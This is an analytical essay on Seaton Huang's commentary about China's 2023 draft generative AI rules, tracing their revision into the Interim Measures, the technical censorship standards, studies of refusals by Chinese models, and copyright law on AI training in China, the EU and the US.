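# Seaton Huang's analysis of China's 2023 generative AI rules

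## What Seaton Huang wrote, and the rules he wrote about

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, asked a group of specialists what the draft would mean for Chinese companies. It published ten replies, including a six-paragraph one by Seaton Huang, in *How will China’s Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future* (2023). The forum appeared on 19 April, with three weeks left for public comment on the draft.

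Huang was then a research associate at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, where he worked on technology and industrial policy in the United States and China. According to his DigiChina profile, he studied and worked in China and speaks fluent Mandarin. He knew the draft closely because he translated it into English with Helen Toner, Zac Haluza and Rogier Creemers (Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). A later Stanford University staff page, *Seaton Huang*, lists him as a geopolitical risk analyst at the Hoover Institution.

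### The six paragraphs

Huang opens by writing that the draft rules settle some questions about Chinese rivals to ChatGPT, but that it is unclear how well equipped firms are to comply.

Huang's second paragraph mostly describes the draft rules. Generated content would have to follow the Socialist Core Values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, and could not subvert state authority. Firms would be legally responsible for their training data and for whatever their systems produced. These requirements are in Articles 4, 5 and 7 of the draft. Huang also gives his own judgement that the draft did not depart from existing policy on censorship.

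In the third paragraph, Huang predicts that firms would "likely" either train on information that China's internet controls had already filtered or turn to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of answers to steer a model towards some outputs and away from others. He expects this to be hard. He is more certain about the resources required, writing that either approach would "surely" take more staff or specialised software.

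In the fourth paragraph, Huang notes that the draft required a security assessment before release, which he expects to mean extra due diligence. He adds that firms including the cybersecurity company QiAnXin had explored selling security models and advice to help providers meet the requirements.

Huang next discusses intellectual property and competition. He infers from the draft's wording that regulators worried about the exploitation of creators' work and about unfair business advantages, and he notes that these worries are not unique to China. He leaves open how a firm could ensure that its training data and output infringe nobody's rights. On competition, he infers that the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms offer a precedent for stopping, for example, a search engine with generative AI from favouring its owner's products. The draft does not explicitly ban this. Article 4 only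 bars companies from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for unfair competition.

In the last paragraph, Huang wrote that Beijing and Chinese companies both seemed committed to the technology, but that given the legal and financial hurdles, it was "unclear" whether the tools would reach the productive potential, profitability and consumer excitement seen in other markets. He was describing the hurdles firms would face "if these Measures are implemented", and the version he analyzed never took effect in that form. A softer text, the Interim Measures, took effect in August 2023. The later performance of Chinese chatbots therefore can't show whether his doubts were justified without some account of which hurdles survived the revision.

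Huang's published analysis covers only the draft, so it doesn't show his view of the final rules. He does not discuss algorithm filing, the entry of an algorithm's details in a CAC register, although Article 6 of the draft requires it in the same sentence as the security assessment. He compares China with other countries only in passing remarks, such as the one about "other markets".

### The regulator and its earlier rules

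According to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), the CAC began in 2011 as an office for managing online content within the propaganda system. Since a reorganisation in 2018, it has sat directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee, as a single institution with one nameplate for the party and another for the state. Laws on cybersecurity (2016), data security (2021) and personal information (2021) extended its powers far beyond content. In 2022, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion and withheld the full decision, citing national security.

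By April 2023 the CAC had already led the writing of two sets of rules on algorithms and AI. The first, on recommendation algorithms, dates from 31 December 2021. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces it to a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance's news apps, where algorithms decided what each user saw. The rules came to address other grievances too. Journalists and academics had documented how delivery companies' software drove couriers into dangerous work, and the final rules include protections for such workers. They also limit price discrimination, give users a right to switch recommendations off, and create the register that Huang passes over.

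The second set covers "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent promoted because "deepfakes" had become politically awkward. These rules require providers to label synthetic text, images, audio and video that might mislead the public, and require users to register under their real names. The CAC and two ministries issued them on 25 November 2022, and they took effect in January 2023. The timing was poor, because OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the rules came out.

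On paper, the deep synthesis rules already applied to chatbots, because they listed text as an output. Sheehan gives two reasons why China drafted new rules within months. First, labeling helps with faked videos but much less with the problems of text from a large language model. Second, the deep synthesis rules covered only services provided over the internet, which left out software running offline. In his reply in the DigiChina forum, he compared the two definitions and found them almost identical, except that the new draft dropped "virtual scenes" and added "code".

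This history supports Huang's judgement about censorship. Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden, made much the same point in the forum, saying that since 2014 the CAC had issued very similar rules for one kind of online content after another. But Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified something new. The deep synthesis rules barely touched on training data, whereas Article 7 of the draft set broad and demanding requirements for it, which gave engineers the most trouble. This does not contradict Huang, because he applied "no departure" only to censorship.

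### From draft to Interim Measures

A government white paper, summarised in Xinhua's *China’s cyber legislation framework basically formed* (2023), ranks Chinese legislation with the Constitution first, followed by laws, administrative regulations and then departmental rules. The national legislature passes laws, the State Council (roughly the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, and individual ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, including the generative AI rules. Departmental rules are legally binding but rank below the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and the draft AI rules relied on those statutes for most of their penalties.

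It is not fully settled whether the CAC can issue departmental rules. DigiChina pointed out in 2022 that such rules come from State Council agencies, and the CAC is formally not one. The personal information law refers to CAC "provisions" where the usual wording is "departmental rules". This uncertainty probably matters little for the Interim Measures, because the National Development and Reform Commission, four ministries and the broadcasting regulator issued them jointly with the CAC. According to Sheehan, the CAC normally writes the draft, then brings in other agencies as co-signatories to secure their support and strengthen enforcement.

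A statute may eventually replace this patchwork. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing an AI law. China still had no dedicated AI law in January 2026, according to *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026). In that commentary, two lawyers at the firm Han Kun discuss another CAC draft, which covers chatbots that simulate human personality and form emotional ties with users.

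The CAC finalized the generative AI rules quickly. The draft had 21 articles, and the CAC took comments on it until 10 May, as Cao (2023) reported in *China invites public opinion on generative AI draft regulation*. The comment period was the customary thirty days. A CAC meeting approved the final version on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed, according to the promulgation order in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The other six bodies agreed, and the order is dated 10 July. The text came out on 13 July, according to Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China’s Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023), a post by the law firm Covington, though some accounts give 10 July as the publication date. The rules took effect on 15 August.

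The text became much milder during those three months. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* and think that industry strongly influenced the changes. They name Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies whose views seem to have counted, along with research institutes attached to ministries. The official explanation, in a set of questions and answers available as the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, first cites an instruction from Xi Jinping at a Politburo meeting to take general-purpose AI seriously, foster innovation and guard against risks. Both accounts can be true, because a regulator ordered to encourage innovation has good reason to listen when companies say a requirement is impossible.

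### Research and development in Article 2

One of the changes concerns who has to obey the rules. In the English version by Huang and colleagues, Article 2 of the draft covers both the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and the provision of services to the public in mainland China. Read literally, that includes a university laboratory that never releases anything.

Toner, who had also worked on the translation, raised the problem in the DigiChina forum. She wrote that holding researchers to the draft's standards would be ambitious and unusual. Yet every article after the opening statement of scope was addressed to providers of products and services, which would seem to leave research out. She wondered what explained the apparent contradiction, and whether a later draft would add duties for earlier stages of the path from research to product.

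The contradiction may come partly from the English translation. In June 2023, Sun and Zeng (2023) objected in a footnote to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* to a "widely circulated translation" of Article 2. They do not say whose, but the wording they quote matches DigiChina's. They read service to the public as a cumulative requirement: the draft covered people who develop or use generative AI products *and* thereby serve the public, and it did not cover development on its own. The Chinese sentence supports their reading. It runs the verbs together (research and develop, use, provide services to the public) with no word for "and to" in the middle, and a single particle at the end turns the whole string into one description of who falls under the rules. This reading mostly resolves Toner's puzzle.

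Article 2 of the final text, in the translation archived as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies the rules to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use the technology but have not offered it to the public there. Toner had wondered whether the regulators would add duties for research, but they added an exemption instead.

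In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a Japanese study of the two texts, 川島 (2025) describes the draft as covering everything from development to service, and the final version as a sharp turn towards innovation. In *平衡与发展*, three lawyers at Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), credit public comments for the exemption and say that it greatly lightened the compliance burden on model development. But if Sun and Zeng have the grammar right, the draft never clearly covered pure research, and the exemption only confirmed a freedom that laboratories arguably already had. It more clearly helped companies that use AI internally. The draft left "the public" undefined, and the Covington lawyers Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan complained in the forum that nobody could tell whether services sold to businesses counted. The exemption covers a bank that gives its own staff a model to draft reports, at least as long as its customers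 cannot use it.

The exemption applies only if the company does not offer the service to the public. A company that launches a public chatbot still has duties over how it trained the model, because Articles 7 and 8 of the Interim Measures govern providers' training data and the human labelling of it. A company exempt from the Interim Measures can still be subject to the earlier rules on deep synthesis and recommendation algorithms, which, as Sun and Zeng note, apply whether the users are individuals, businesses or the public.

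The change matters less for Huang's commentary than it might seem. He wrote about firms that release products to consumers, and nothing in his six paragraphs depends on laboratories or internal tools. Those firms were still subject to the rules, but they could now be more certain that the CAC's generative AI rules would not apply while they built and tested a model before launch.

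## Content control and how a company can comply

Huang claims that the draft continued existing censorship policy and that companies would comply by pre-filtering training data or using RLHF. The first claim is mostly right about what the draft banned, but less so about what it required of companies. Pre-filtering and RLHF are both real methods, but in practice companies need both of them and a third method.

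### Old prohibitions and new duties

Article 4 of the draft banned a long list of content. In the English version that Huang worked on, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), the list runs from subversion and separatism through terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography to false information and content that "may upset economic order or social order". The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 already forbade people to use the internet for nearly all of this, in nearly the same sequence. The draft went further only at the end of the list, where it banned all false information, not just false information that disrupts the economic or social order, and separately banned anything that might disrupt that order, even if it was true.

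CAC rules from 2019 on online content have similar requirements. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) explains that content producers may not publish illegal information, such as material that endangers national security, and must also resist "unhealthy" information, which includes vulgarity and incitement to regional prejudice. Platforms must review posts and comments, patrol their pages in real time and deal with rumours. In the DigiChina forum, Creemers also found the draft's liability for major providers and its security requirements similar to earlier regulation.

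Huang's explanation of the Socialist Core Values is weaker. He reasonably calls the term "nebulous", but says it has for years meant "the general decorum expected of Chinese citizens". Only four of the twelve official values (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness) describe how a citizen should behave, and even those involve more than decorum. The others are goals for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony) or for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law).

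TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, spelled out what the term means for AI in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Eight kinds of content violate the values: incitement to subvert the state, harm to national security or the country's image, separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that laws or regulations prohibit. Most of the list concerns the security of the state, whereas Huang's gloss, taken literally, suggests a rule about politeness.

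Chatbots still gave the censors a new problem. Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pointed out in the forum that the existing censorship system controls searches and monitors forbidden terms, while a chatbot answers whatever an individual user asks. He thought that keyword censorship would not work on such models, and that the CAC was therefore pushing companies towards "political alignment" during development, which he called new territory for the regulator. Huang could accept all of that, since the CAC can change how it enforces bans without changing what is banned.

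Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, raised a stronger objection, about the requirement in Article 4 that generated content be "true and accurate". Chen wrote that language models learn patterns in text and do not learn to tell truth from falsehood, and that the draft did not define truth. It was unclear, for instance, whether a correct but incomplete answer would comply. Earlier rules targeted rumours, which is much less demanding than making a company guarantee that every answer is correct. Sheehan also described the requirement as new. On this point the draft did depart from existing content policy, and Huang's commentary does not mention it.

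The final text dropped the guarantee of accuracy. Article 4 of the Interim Measures, in the AGORA copy, instead calls for effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service. Article 7 changed in the same way, from requiring that training data be accurate to requiring measures to improve accuracy. Sun and Zeng describe this as a shift from obligations about outcomes to obligations about conduct. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from the German think tank MERICS, reports that Chinese AI experts had asked for major changes to the data clause and calls such guarantees an enormous task.

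The list of banned content also moved closer to existing law. The Interim Measures refer to content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, replace "false information" with "fake and harmful information", and drop the catch-all about upsetting order, though they add harm to the nation's image. Huang's first claim therefore fits the Interim Measures better than it fits the draft he was writing about.

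### Who answers for the output

Article 5 of the draft made a provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever its system generated, even when customers reached the model through a programming interface and built their own products on it. Toner, who disclosed that she sat on OpenAI's board, found this appealingly simple but expected practical problems, because the original developer would be liable for a customer's choices about how to design an app or restrict its users. She wondered whether the clause would survive the comment period.

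The Interim Measures mostly keep the draft's approach to responsibility for content. Article 9 holds the provider responsible, and Article 22 still counts companies that offer a model through an interface as providers. According to Sun and Zeng, the draft called providers "generated content producers", a new and undefined term, but the final text calls them "producers of online information content", a term from the CAC's 2019 rules. This term fits awkwardly because users, not providers, prompt each answer. Sun and Zeng think the extent of the duty may become clear only when the CAC investigates a company.

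A business that builds a public chatbot on another firm's model also meets the definition of a provider, and the Interim Measures do not divide responsibility between the two companies. Providers must sign agreements with registered users that set out each side's rights and obligations. Sun and Zeng do not think a provider can use such an agreement to pass on all of its liability.

### Censored data, RLHF and filters

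A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Huang's first method is to train the model on "pre-firewalled information", which is text from behind China's internet controls. If a company uses only this text, the training data will seldom mention banned subjects, so the model will have little to repeat about them.

The method has obvious weaknesses. It reduces the supply of text, and Toner had warned that the amount of available data was already a bottleneck for the most advanced models. Users can supply the missing facts in their questions. A model with no information about a subject may also generate false claims about it.

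RLHF comes later, once the model can write. The model produces several answers to a prompt, people rate them according to written rules, and the company trains a second model to predict those ratings. It then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. To censor the chatbot, the company would instruct raters to prefer a refusal, or the official line, on certain subjects. The company can then train on more varied text, since the model may refuse to discuss an event even if its training data covers it. But the information usually stays in the model, and an unusual question may bring it out. If raters score cautious answers too highly, the model also starts to refuse harmless requests.

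Companies' third option is to filter each question before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Huang only touches on this when he mentions software for "internal censorship mechanisms". Triolo gave a more complete forecast than Huang, in which companies would combine controlled data sources, RLHF and guardrails on sensitive topics. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, similarly writes that firms have to keep politically sensitive data out of training and filter the output.

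Under Article 15 of the draft, providers would have had to filter any rule-breaking content that they discovered or that users reported. Within three months, they would also have had to prevent the model from generating it again, through methods such as further training. This is hard to guarantee, because retraining makes an answer less likely without ruling it out.

Article 14 of the Interim Measures has no such deadline. Providers must promptly stop generating and transmitting illegal content, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. Sun and Zeng's summary of this article leaves out the retraining, but the duty remains. The draft applied it to any output that fell short of the rules, including plain factual mistakes, while the final version applies it to illegal content and adds the duty to report.

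### What the technical standards require

The committee's 2024 standard, TC260-003, sets numerical requirements that the Interim Measures leave out, for how clean training data must be and how often a chatbot must refuse. Companies use the standard for the assessment they submit when they register a service. Its drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, SenseTime and Zhipu AI, which are themselves subject to the tests. The standard lists 31 risks: the eight violations of the Socialist Core Values, nine kinds of discrimination, and 14 others that range from copyright infringement to unreliable medical information.

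To control content, a company must assess each source of training data before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or unhealthy. The company must check the data again after collection, then filter all of it using keywords, human sampling and classification models (programs that sort text into categories). Companies also may not train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies, a rule very close to what Huang predicted. They may still use foreign text if they balance it reasonably with domestic sources.

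The same standard also calls for something like Huang's second method. Companies must use targeted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to correct safety problems that appear in service. The people who label training data need instruction and regular re-examination, nobody may both label and review within one task, and a reviewer must approve every item of safety data. Companies must also use filters to screen what users type, and take measures such as suspending service after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row, or five in a day.

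The assessment then puts the data and the model through these tests:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers to test questions, checked separately by people, keywords and classification models | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of the 31 risks |
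| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test prevents a company from complying by making its model refuse every political question. Its questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups, national image and heroic martyrs, among other subjects, with at least 20 on each. The pass marks also allow some errors, since a model can answer one in twenty of the questions it should refuse and still pass.

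Keyword lists remain in use despite Triolo's doubts, as one layer of control among several. The standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 entries, updated weekly, with at least 200 words for each Core Values risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The category minimums add up to only 2,500, so companies choose most of the list themselves. The drafters distinguish "shall" from "should", and a company that misses a "should" can still meet the standard in full. The length of the keyword list is a "should", but the pass marks in the table are requirements.

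Companies need labellers, reviewers, classification models for all 31 risks and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, which supports Huang's statement that compliance would "surely" take more people or specialised software. The added cost is harder to estimate, because developers would pay for some of the labelling anyway to make their chatbots more useful.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) keeps the table's numbers but moves most of them into an appendix of reference methods. The main text retains the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers. The section on training data no longer includes the clause on blocked information, but companies must still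 filter illegal and unhealthy information out of all training data. Models that run on a user's own device now need keyword checks and safety logs. The translators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese firms compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

Training data also have their own standard, which China finalised in April 2025. The draft, in CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, lists criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem.

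In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu give a few examples of what companies do in practice, quoted from the CAC's own reports on an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025. Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and set stricter rules for collecting web pages. Two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, improved the software that recognises and blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator was reporting its own successes, so the examples deserve some caution, but they show that data selection and filtering were in use at the same time.

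### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton also measured the results in a 2026 paper. They asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in both Chinese and English, and aimed to ask each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

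In Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models ranged from zero to 2.8%. Chinese models also gave more completely wrong answers, about 8% to 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the others. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao is nearby.

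Pan and Xu tried to judge how much of this came from the training data. Decades of censorship have left gaps in Chinese text, so a model that had only absorbed those gaps should do much worse in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese and American models were also much closer together on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu conclude that training data may explain part of the gap but not all of it. They also caution that their study does not prove regulation caused the refusals.

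The language comparison detects accidental bias better than it detects Huang's first method, because a company that deliberately cleans its data can also clean the English text, producing similar gaps in both languages. The count of refusals is also ambiguous, because it includes short answers with phrases such as "I do not know". *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, had the same problem, because some apparent refusals came from models that did not recognise the person.

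Three of Pan and Xu's four Chinese models date from 2023. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including newer Chinese ones such as Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied the setting between China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. Whether a request involved organising people mattered more than whether it supported or opposed the government, which matches earlier research on how China censors social media.

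Their broader comparison was inconclusive. Across 58 matched pairs of harmful requests, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other kinds. Chance could easily have produced that difference (p = 0.243), and it disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

Missing data alone does not easily explain the result for place names. Helping to organise a petition requires no forbidden knowledge, and the same models were more willing to help when the setting was Atlanta instead of Beijing. This suggests that later training or filters are responsible, but Liu and colleagues write only that the difference could come from the original training data, later training, explicit safety policies or some combination. They also count blocks by a provider's platform as refusals, so their refusal counts do not separate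 the model's own behaviour from that of the software around it.

Training data can carry Chinese censorship even when no company intends it. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers examined Chinese media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training language models, and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents. The effects may reach models built outside China, although Fortune notes that there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. To separate the effect of such data from that of RLHF, researchers would have to test the same model, without filters, before and after its later training. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues did this.

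## Copyright and fair competition in China, the United States and the European Union

Huang writes that worries about intellectual property "are not unique to the Chinese context," and rights holders have indeed taken AI companies to court in the United States, Europe and China. He also asks how firms can train models and generate content without infringing, which is a difficult question. In September 2026, China's highest court declined to answer the part about training.

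### Article 7 before and after the revision

Article 7 of the draft made providers responsible for the legality of their data sources and prohibited training data from containing "content infringing intellectual property rights", in the translation by Huang and colleagues. Toner found this clause opaque, writing in the DigiChina forum that the copyright status of text scraped from the web is murky.

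The wording is also ambiguous. On a narrow reading, developers had to remove only material that itself infringes copyright, such as a pirated novel, and the clause did not settle whether training on a legally bought copy needs the author's permission. On a broad reading, they had to leave out every protected work they had no licence for. Either way, a developer had to guarantee the contents of its whole dataset, which Sheehan thought would be a challenge for models trained on text from millions of websites.

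The final Article 7, in the AGORA copy, requires developers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources and not to infringe others' lawfully held intellectual property rights. A developer therefore needs to know where its data and any model it builds on came from, and needs a legal basis for using protected works. But the Interim Measures do not specify whether training on a book infringes the author's rights, so the answer depends on copyright law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) calls the clause "most likely, intentionally vague".

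The CAC softened the clause on infringement less than the one on accuracy, and the ban is still absolute. Copyright owners can still sue, but the penalties are milder. Sun and Zeng point out that the final text removed the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations that no other law covered.

The 2024 technical standard also requires a company to put someone in charge of intellectual property, check for infringement risks before training, and leave out any infringing material it finds.

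### Training on novels in China

*China GenAI Litigation Update*, by Ran, Sheng Huang (not Seaton Huang) and colleagues (2026), explains that China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission. The list does not include commercial AI training, such as training a public chatbot on thousands of copyrighted novels. It ends with a catch-all for other circumstances set out in laws and administrative regulations. The Interim Measures are departmental rules, which rank below both, so the CAC could not have used Article 7 to create an exception.

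Some Chinese scholars think the company might win anyway. They argue that training breaks books into fragments and uses them as statistical samples, so it never uses the authors' expression, which is what copyright protects. This argument is less convincing if the chatbot can output long passages from the books. Others argue that loading a book briefly into a computer's memory does not legally count as copying. That would not help a company that keeps the novels on its hard drives. Ran and colleagues think such storage would probably count as reproduction.

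The best-known Chinese rulings concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and deal mainly with what AI services generate. In the first, from February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court found a company liable because its website produced images much like Ultraman when users typed his name. According to Ran and colleagues, the court did not consider whether the company was at fault until it set the damages, which came to 10,000 yuan.

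The Guangzhou court refused to order the company to delete training data, but this is weak evidence about how a court would treat a company that trained its own model. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that a third party supplied the image tool and that the ruling did not address training. Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices in the Training of Large AI* interprets the refusal more broadly, as a clear signal that judges prefer to block infringing output and leave training alone.

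In the second case, users of a Hangzhou company's platform uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train LoRA models, small add-ons that teach an image generator a particular character or style. The appeal court ruled in December 2024 that the platform had not infringed directly but was liable for failing to take reasonable care. The court considered how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made money and what it had done to prevent copying. The rights holder had asked for 300,000 yuan and received 30,000.

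Lawyers disagree about what this case means for AI training. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co., Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* calls it the first Chinese judgment to find that AI training is fair use. The court did favour a more lenient standard for training than for output. But Ran and colleagues point out that nobody presented evidence that the company had trained its own base model on Ultraman. The trial court mentioned fair use only to explain that the platform did not have to delete every Ultraman picture, because users might have lawful reasons to keep some. Ran and colleagues seem to be right, and the remarks on leniency are better evidence of the judges' attitude than of the law.

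A Shanghai court came closer to the question in November 2025. A user named Li had trained a LoRA model on pictures of Medusa, a character from a Chinese animated series, and published it for commercial purposes. According to the summary in *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the court found unlawful reproduction when Li extracted the source material and throughout the model's training, publication and use. This finding weighs against the hypothetical company, but Li copied one character and also distributed the results, so a court could treat a chatbot trained on thousands of novels differently. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that what appears to be the same ruling was upheld on appeal.

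The Shanghai court cleared the platform that hosted Li's model, and its reasons partly resolve Huang's question about output. The platform had warned users, set up a complaints system, promptly removed infringing models and updated its screening. The Hangzhou company also pointed to its intellectual property terms and a procedure for removing content, but the court in its case wanted it to do more to prevent infringement. Companies apparently need to look for obvious infringement as well as respond to complaints.

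On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on AI disputes to guide lower courts. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that a person who sues over harm caused by AI must generally prove fault, unless existing law provides otherwise. This rule looks closer to the Hangzhou approach than to the Guangzhou one. A developer that denies copyright infringement may also have to produce evidence about its training data, so the company with the novels might need to show where it got them.

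The court left open whether training on copyrighted works is legal. The judges had not agreed on fair use of training data, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People’s Congress & the Supreme People’s Court* (2026). On the same day, the National Copyright Administration published a plan for 2026 to 2030 that proposes a fair-use system for training data, as CADE's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026) reports. Given the wording of the catch-all clause, the legislature or the State Council would probably have to act before the plan could protect anyone.

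### The same novels in the European Union

European law is clearer on the company's case. An exception in a 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including a business, to copy works for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in them. The company must have lawful access to the works, and the rights holders must not have opted out. For online works, they can opt out in a form that software can read. The company has a good case if it bought the novels and nobody opted out, but it cannot rely on the exception if it downloaded pirated copies or ignored an opt-out.

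The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

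This doesn't settle what happens if the model memorises the novels. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) lists two German cases that show the difference between compiling a dataset and memorising its contents. A Hamburg appeal court found that a nonprofit's dataset fell within an exception for text and data mining. But a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because prompts could make its models reproduce song lyrics, which the court took as proof that the models contained copies. German rulings do not bind courts in other member states, but if those courts follow Munich, a company could respect every opt-out and still infringe because its model had memorised some passages.

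### The same novels in the United States

The United States has no specific rule for AI training. Its courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose, the nature of the original work, how much of the work the defendant copied and the effect on the work's market. This test is more flexible than the Chinese list, but a company may not know whether its use is fair until a court rules on it.

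In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that it was, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not shown that its model harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, since large numbers of generated books could reduce sales of the originals. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competition for authors.

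The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use ruled against the developer, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. ROSS Intelligence had developed its legal search tool using headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment, from the legal database Westlaw. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. In the court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw by using the material for a very similar purpose.

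Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The facts matter more than this dispute for the company with the novels. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that ROSS's tool did not generate content, that legal summaries involve relatively little creativity, and that ROSS competed more directly with its source than the AI companies in the larger lawsuits do. Novels are much more creative than headnotes, which helps the authors, but a general chatbot is a less direct substitute for a novel than ROSS's tool was for its source, which helps the company. The decision does not bind California courts, where the two cases about books began.

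Huang was therefore right that the worry is international, but a company cannot rely on the same legal approach everywhere. EU legislation allows commercial text mining but lets authors opt out. American courts have settled that a company can lose in court if it copies a competitor's material to build a similar product, but they have not settled whether training a chatbot is generally fair use. China's rules require training data to come from lawful sources, and its courts have held platforms liable for output, but training on novels remains legally risky. Using pirated copies increases the risk in all three systems.

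### Search tools that favour their owners

Huang cited the recommendation rules as a precedent for stopping this kind of favouritism. Sheehan writes that regulators added a ban on anti-competitive uses of algorithms to them while cracking down on China's large technology platforms in 2021.

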